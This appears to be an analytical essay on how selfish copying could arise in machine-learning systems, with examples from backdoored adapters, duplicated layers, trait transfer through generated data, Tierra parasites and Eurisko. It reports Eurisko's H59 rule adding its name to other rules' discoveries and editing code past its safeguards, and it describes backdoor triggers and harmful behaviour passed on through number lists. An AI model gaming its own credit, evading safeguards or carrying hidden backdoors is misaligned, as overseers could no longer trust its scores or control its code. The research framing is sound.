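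An adapter can spread while making the models that use it worse, if people choose it for a visible benefit and overlook the harm. In 2024 Hongyi Liu and colleagues described how an attacker could exploit this by sharing an adapter with a hidden backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In that case the attacker plans both the harm and how it will spread. Harm could also arise by accident and spread with a useful adapter, as mutations spread with a driver inside an inversion. But an adapter does nothing to copy itself, and it could become better at spreading only if people kept producing variants and picking the ones that spread best.

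### Duplicating units, experts and layers

Some training methods copy parts of a network within it. Net2Net, a method from 2015, widens a network by copying units and dividing each copy's outgoing weights so that the output stays the same.

In the four-parameter network from the earlier worked example, the harmful part had *c* = 0.4 and *d* = −0.5, so *cd* contributed −0.2. Duplicating it gives two copies, each with *c* = 0.4 and *d* = −0.25, which leaves the output and the error unchanged. After one training step of the same size as before, each copy has *c* = 0.385 and *d* = −0.226. Together they contribute −0.174, compared with −0.176 without the duplication, so training weakens the two copies together about as fast as it weakened the original.

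In some methods a rule chooses which parts to copy, and in others the developers do. Lemeng Wu and colleagues derived a rule in 2019 that splits the units whose splitting would lower the loss most, so a unit is copied when that helps the whole network. In sparse upcycling, a Google method from 2022, developers start a mixture-of-experts model by copying the same layers of an ordinary model into every expert. To build its SOLAR model in 2023, the company Upstage took two copies of a 32-layer model, dropped the last eight layers of one and the first eight of the other, and stacked the rest. The original model's 16 middle layers appear twice only because the developers chose that cut.

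DeepSeek comes closer to letting a part's activity determine how many copies of it there are. When people use its models, it runs extra copies of the busiest experts on other machines to share the work. The copies all do the same calculation, so they don't change the model's answers or give an expert more influence over them.

### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers often train a new model on text that an earlier one wrote, which passes on behaviour without copying any weights. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that this can transmit traits the text doesn't appear to contain. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls about 12% of the time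 before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

A more worrying trait also passed through the lists of numbers. The researchers started with a model that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after training on insecure computer code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A model trained on the remaining lists gave harmful answers almost 10% of the time, while the original model, before any of this training, gave none.

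The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. A network with two weights, *p* and *q*, shows why. Both weights start at 0, the preference for owls is *p*, and the output on number tasks is *p* + *q*. Suppose one copy, the teacher, has *p* raised to 0.1, so its number output is also 0.1. Another copy, the student, trains to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.05. The student now matches the teacher's number output and has half the teacher's preference for owls. If a differently built student computed its number output as *q* − *p*, the same training would lower *p* to −0.05.

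Another student trained on the first student's numbers would also end with *p* at 0.05, so in this example the trait would not fade over generations of models. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any inputs, cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait.

A trait that spreads through a teacher network's text can reach other networks even if it isn't useful. But the number of copies depends on how many developers train on that text, and they choose it for reasons other than the trait. To spread because of its own effects, the trait would have to increase the share of later training data that comes from networks that have it.

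That could happen if models helped select the data. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models acting as judges tend to rate their own text above other text. Suppose a judge keeps 60% of the text in its own style and 40% of the rest, and later models learn both the style and the preference for it. If the style starts out in half of the text, its share rises to 60%, 69% and then 77% over three rounds, even if it is no better than the alternatives. The style and the preference would spread together, like the peacock's tail and the peahen's taste for it. Developers could interrupt this by using a judge that doesn't share the preference.

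### Parasites in Tierra

Two older systems, neither of which used gradient descent, gave parts much more influence over copying or scoring. In Tierra, a simulated computer built by the biologist Thomas Ray and described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991), programs copied themselves. Its memory held 60,000 instructions, and Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that measured its own length, reserved a space of that size and copied itself there. The simulator occasionally made copying errors, and it deleted programs whenever the memory was about 80% full, starting with the oldest and those that made the most mistakes. No program could overwrite another, but any program could run another's instructions.

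Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Changing a single bit could turn the marker for a program's copying routine into the marker for its end. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could copy themselves by running the routine of a nearby complete program. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, reports that the parasites could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy. They resemble *Alu*, the short human element that spreads by using the LINE's copying protein.

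Other programs evolved in response:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself with its own routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Used a nearby program's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself, and the 45-instruction parasite died out beside it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Got round the resistance and persisted beside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Took over parasites that used its routine, so that they copied it instead of themselves |
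| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Reproduced only next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | Took control as it passed between two social programs |

According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

The parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them for space and processor time. When hosts became rare, the parasites found no copying routine nearby and died off, and the hosts recovered. In one experiment, Ray started with 20 sizes of host and no mutation, and eight sizes remained at the end. When he included a parasite, 16 remained, counting the parasite.

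Tierra therefore had heritable variation, independent copying, local advantage and many rounds of competition, but no whole that reproduced. The parasites were complete programs sharing a memory, so they did not defect from a larger unit as a transposon does. The cheaters came closer, because they exploited cooperation that the social programs needed to reproduce.

The parasite's advantage also depended on how the simulator divided processor time. When every program got equal time, a 45-instruction program could copy itself about 1.8 times as often as an 80-instruction one. If programs got time in proportion to their length, the shorter program would lose that advantage. Ray could set either rule, but he studied the parasites in detail only in runs that favoured small programs. A fair rule for dividing time can thus reduce the advantage of selfish copying, much as fair meiosis does in animals.

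### The Eurisko rule that took credit

The program Eurisko stored rules of thumb, called heuristics, and could apply them to one another to create new ones. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how each rule had a score for its usefulness, called Worth, between 0 and 1,000. When several rules were relevant and otherwise equal, the program preferred the one with the higher Worth. Eurisko designed fleets that won a national war game tournament in 1981 and 1982.

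The program also recorded where its contents came from. According to the journalist George Johnson, every entry at first named Lenat as its creator, but the names of heuristics gradually replaced his. One of the first rules that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat found that whenever another rule produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the rules could alter any code in the program, including safeguards. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rules could not change it.

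Eurisko produced such rules by copying. One heuristic was to make more general versions of operators that had often succeeded, so a successful rule could lead to altered copies of itself. In one case, Eurisko copied a rule called H12 and replaced "and" with "or" in its relevance test. The copy passed this test much more often than H12 but was not actually relevant any more often. Other parts of Eurisko suppressed the copy by deleting it and creating several rules that would have prevented it, one of which became permanent.

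H59 is a weaker example of selfish copying, because Lenat doesn't report that it left any copies. It gained credit, which Lenat blamed on the rules' access to the code, and this presumably made the program use it more often. In a comment on *Demons in Imperfect Search*, one reader bet that Eurisko would have stayed stuck with this rule. That seems likely, since a Worth of 999 left almost no room for a better version to score higher.

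### Coalitions and circuits

*Fruit of Preterition*, a June 2026 essay written under the mentorship of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, sets out a theory of how replicators form larger units. Its author wants the theory "to apply to circuits in Claude", Anthropic's language model. This would treat circuits, which are subnetworks, as competitors without relying on visible copying of this kind. The essay argues for the biological part of the theory and leaves the neural part to later posts.

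The essay starts from the rule of thumb from the mitochondria experiments that selection among *N* individuals can't act on differences in success much smaller than 1/*N*. Parts whose individual effects are too small may still come under selection if they act through a shared core. The essay's example is the cell's central chemical cycle, which many pathways feed into or draw on. Selection can tune a pathway connected to the cycle because the pathway affects many processes, but the pathway loses fine control over each of them. The essay suggests that groups of parts sharing a core persist partly because selection keeps improving them.

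The essay then describes how cooperating replicators could become a new individual. The group must be able to exclude defectors from outside, police those that arise within it, and suppress competition among its members. It then reproduces as a unit, with its members as something like its genome. The essay presents this route as plausible but doesn't claim it is inevitable.

Policing remains incomplete because selection on the group is noisy. Suppose a part gains *s* by defecting and its host loses *r* × *s*. According to the essay, defection can evolve and persist if

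1/*N*_part ≤ *s* ≤ 1/(*r* × *N*_host),

where the two values of *N* are the effective population sizes of parts and hosts. With 100,000 parts, 1,000 hosts and *r* = 0.1, this covers gains from 0.001% to 1%. If the host loses as much as the part gains, the upper limit falls to 0.1%.

The inequality covers only harm too small for selection on hosts to act on. The P element and the *t* haplotype do much more harm, and they spread because their transmission advantage outweighs it. The essay's model therefore describes only mild defection and would miss the cases that damage a population most.

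The essay also argues that leftover conflict is useful because it supplies variation for later selection. This is harder to accept, since selection doesn't normally preserve something for a later benefit. The essay replies that a lineage can evolve to give up immediate gains if they carry a rare risk of extinction. In its example, a group in one habitat grows tenfold in 99% of generations and dies out in the rest, while a group in another grows by 10% every generation. The group in the first habitat has a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations and about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000. The author calls the model contrived and claims only that such effects are possible in principle.

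The essay says it will derive the correspondences for neural networks and the conditions under which they hold, but it does neither. Its one concrete suggestion, in a note, is that some circuits might police others by detecting anomalies. Another note acknowledges that persistent lineages would be hard to identify even for the cell's chemical pathways.

That difficulty is greater for circuits. Using the inequality requires knowing the number of copies of a part and the number of competing hosts. Researchers could estimate both for adapters that people share online, and could count the hosts in population-based training. A single training run has only one host, and a circuit has no copies to count. Applying the theory there would require defining a circuit's descendants or replacing the population sizes with another measure of noise.
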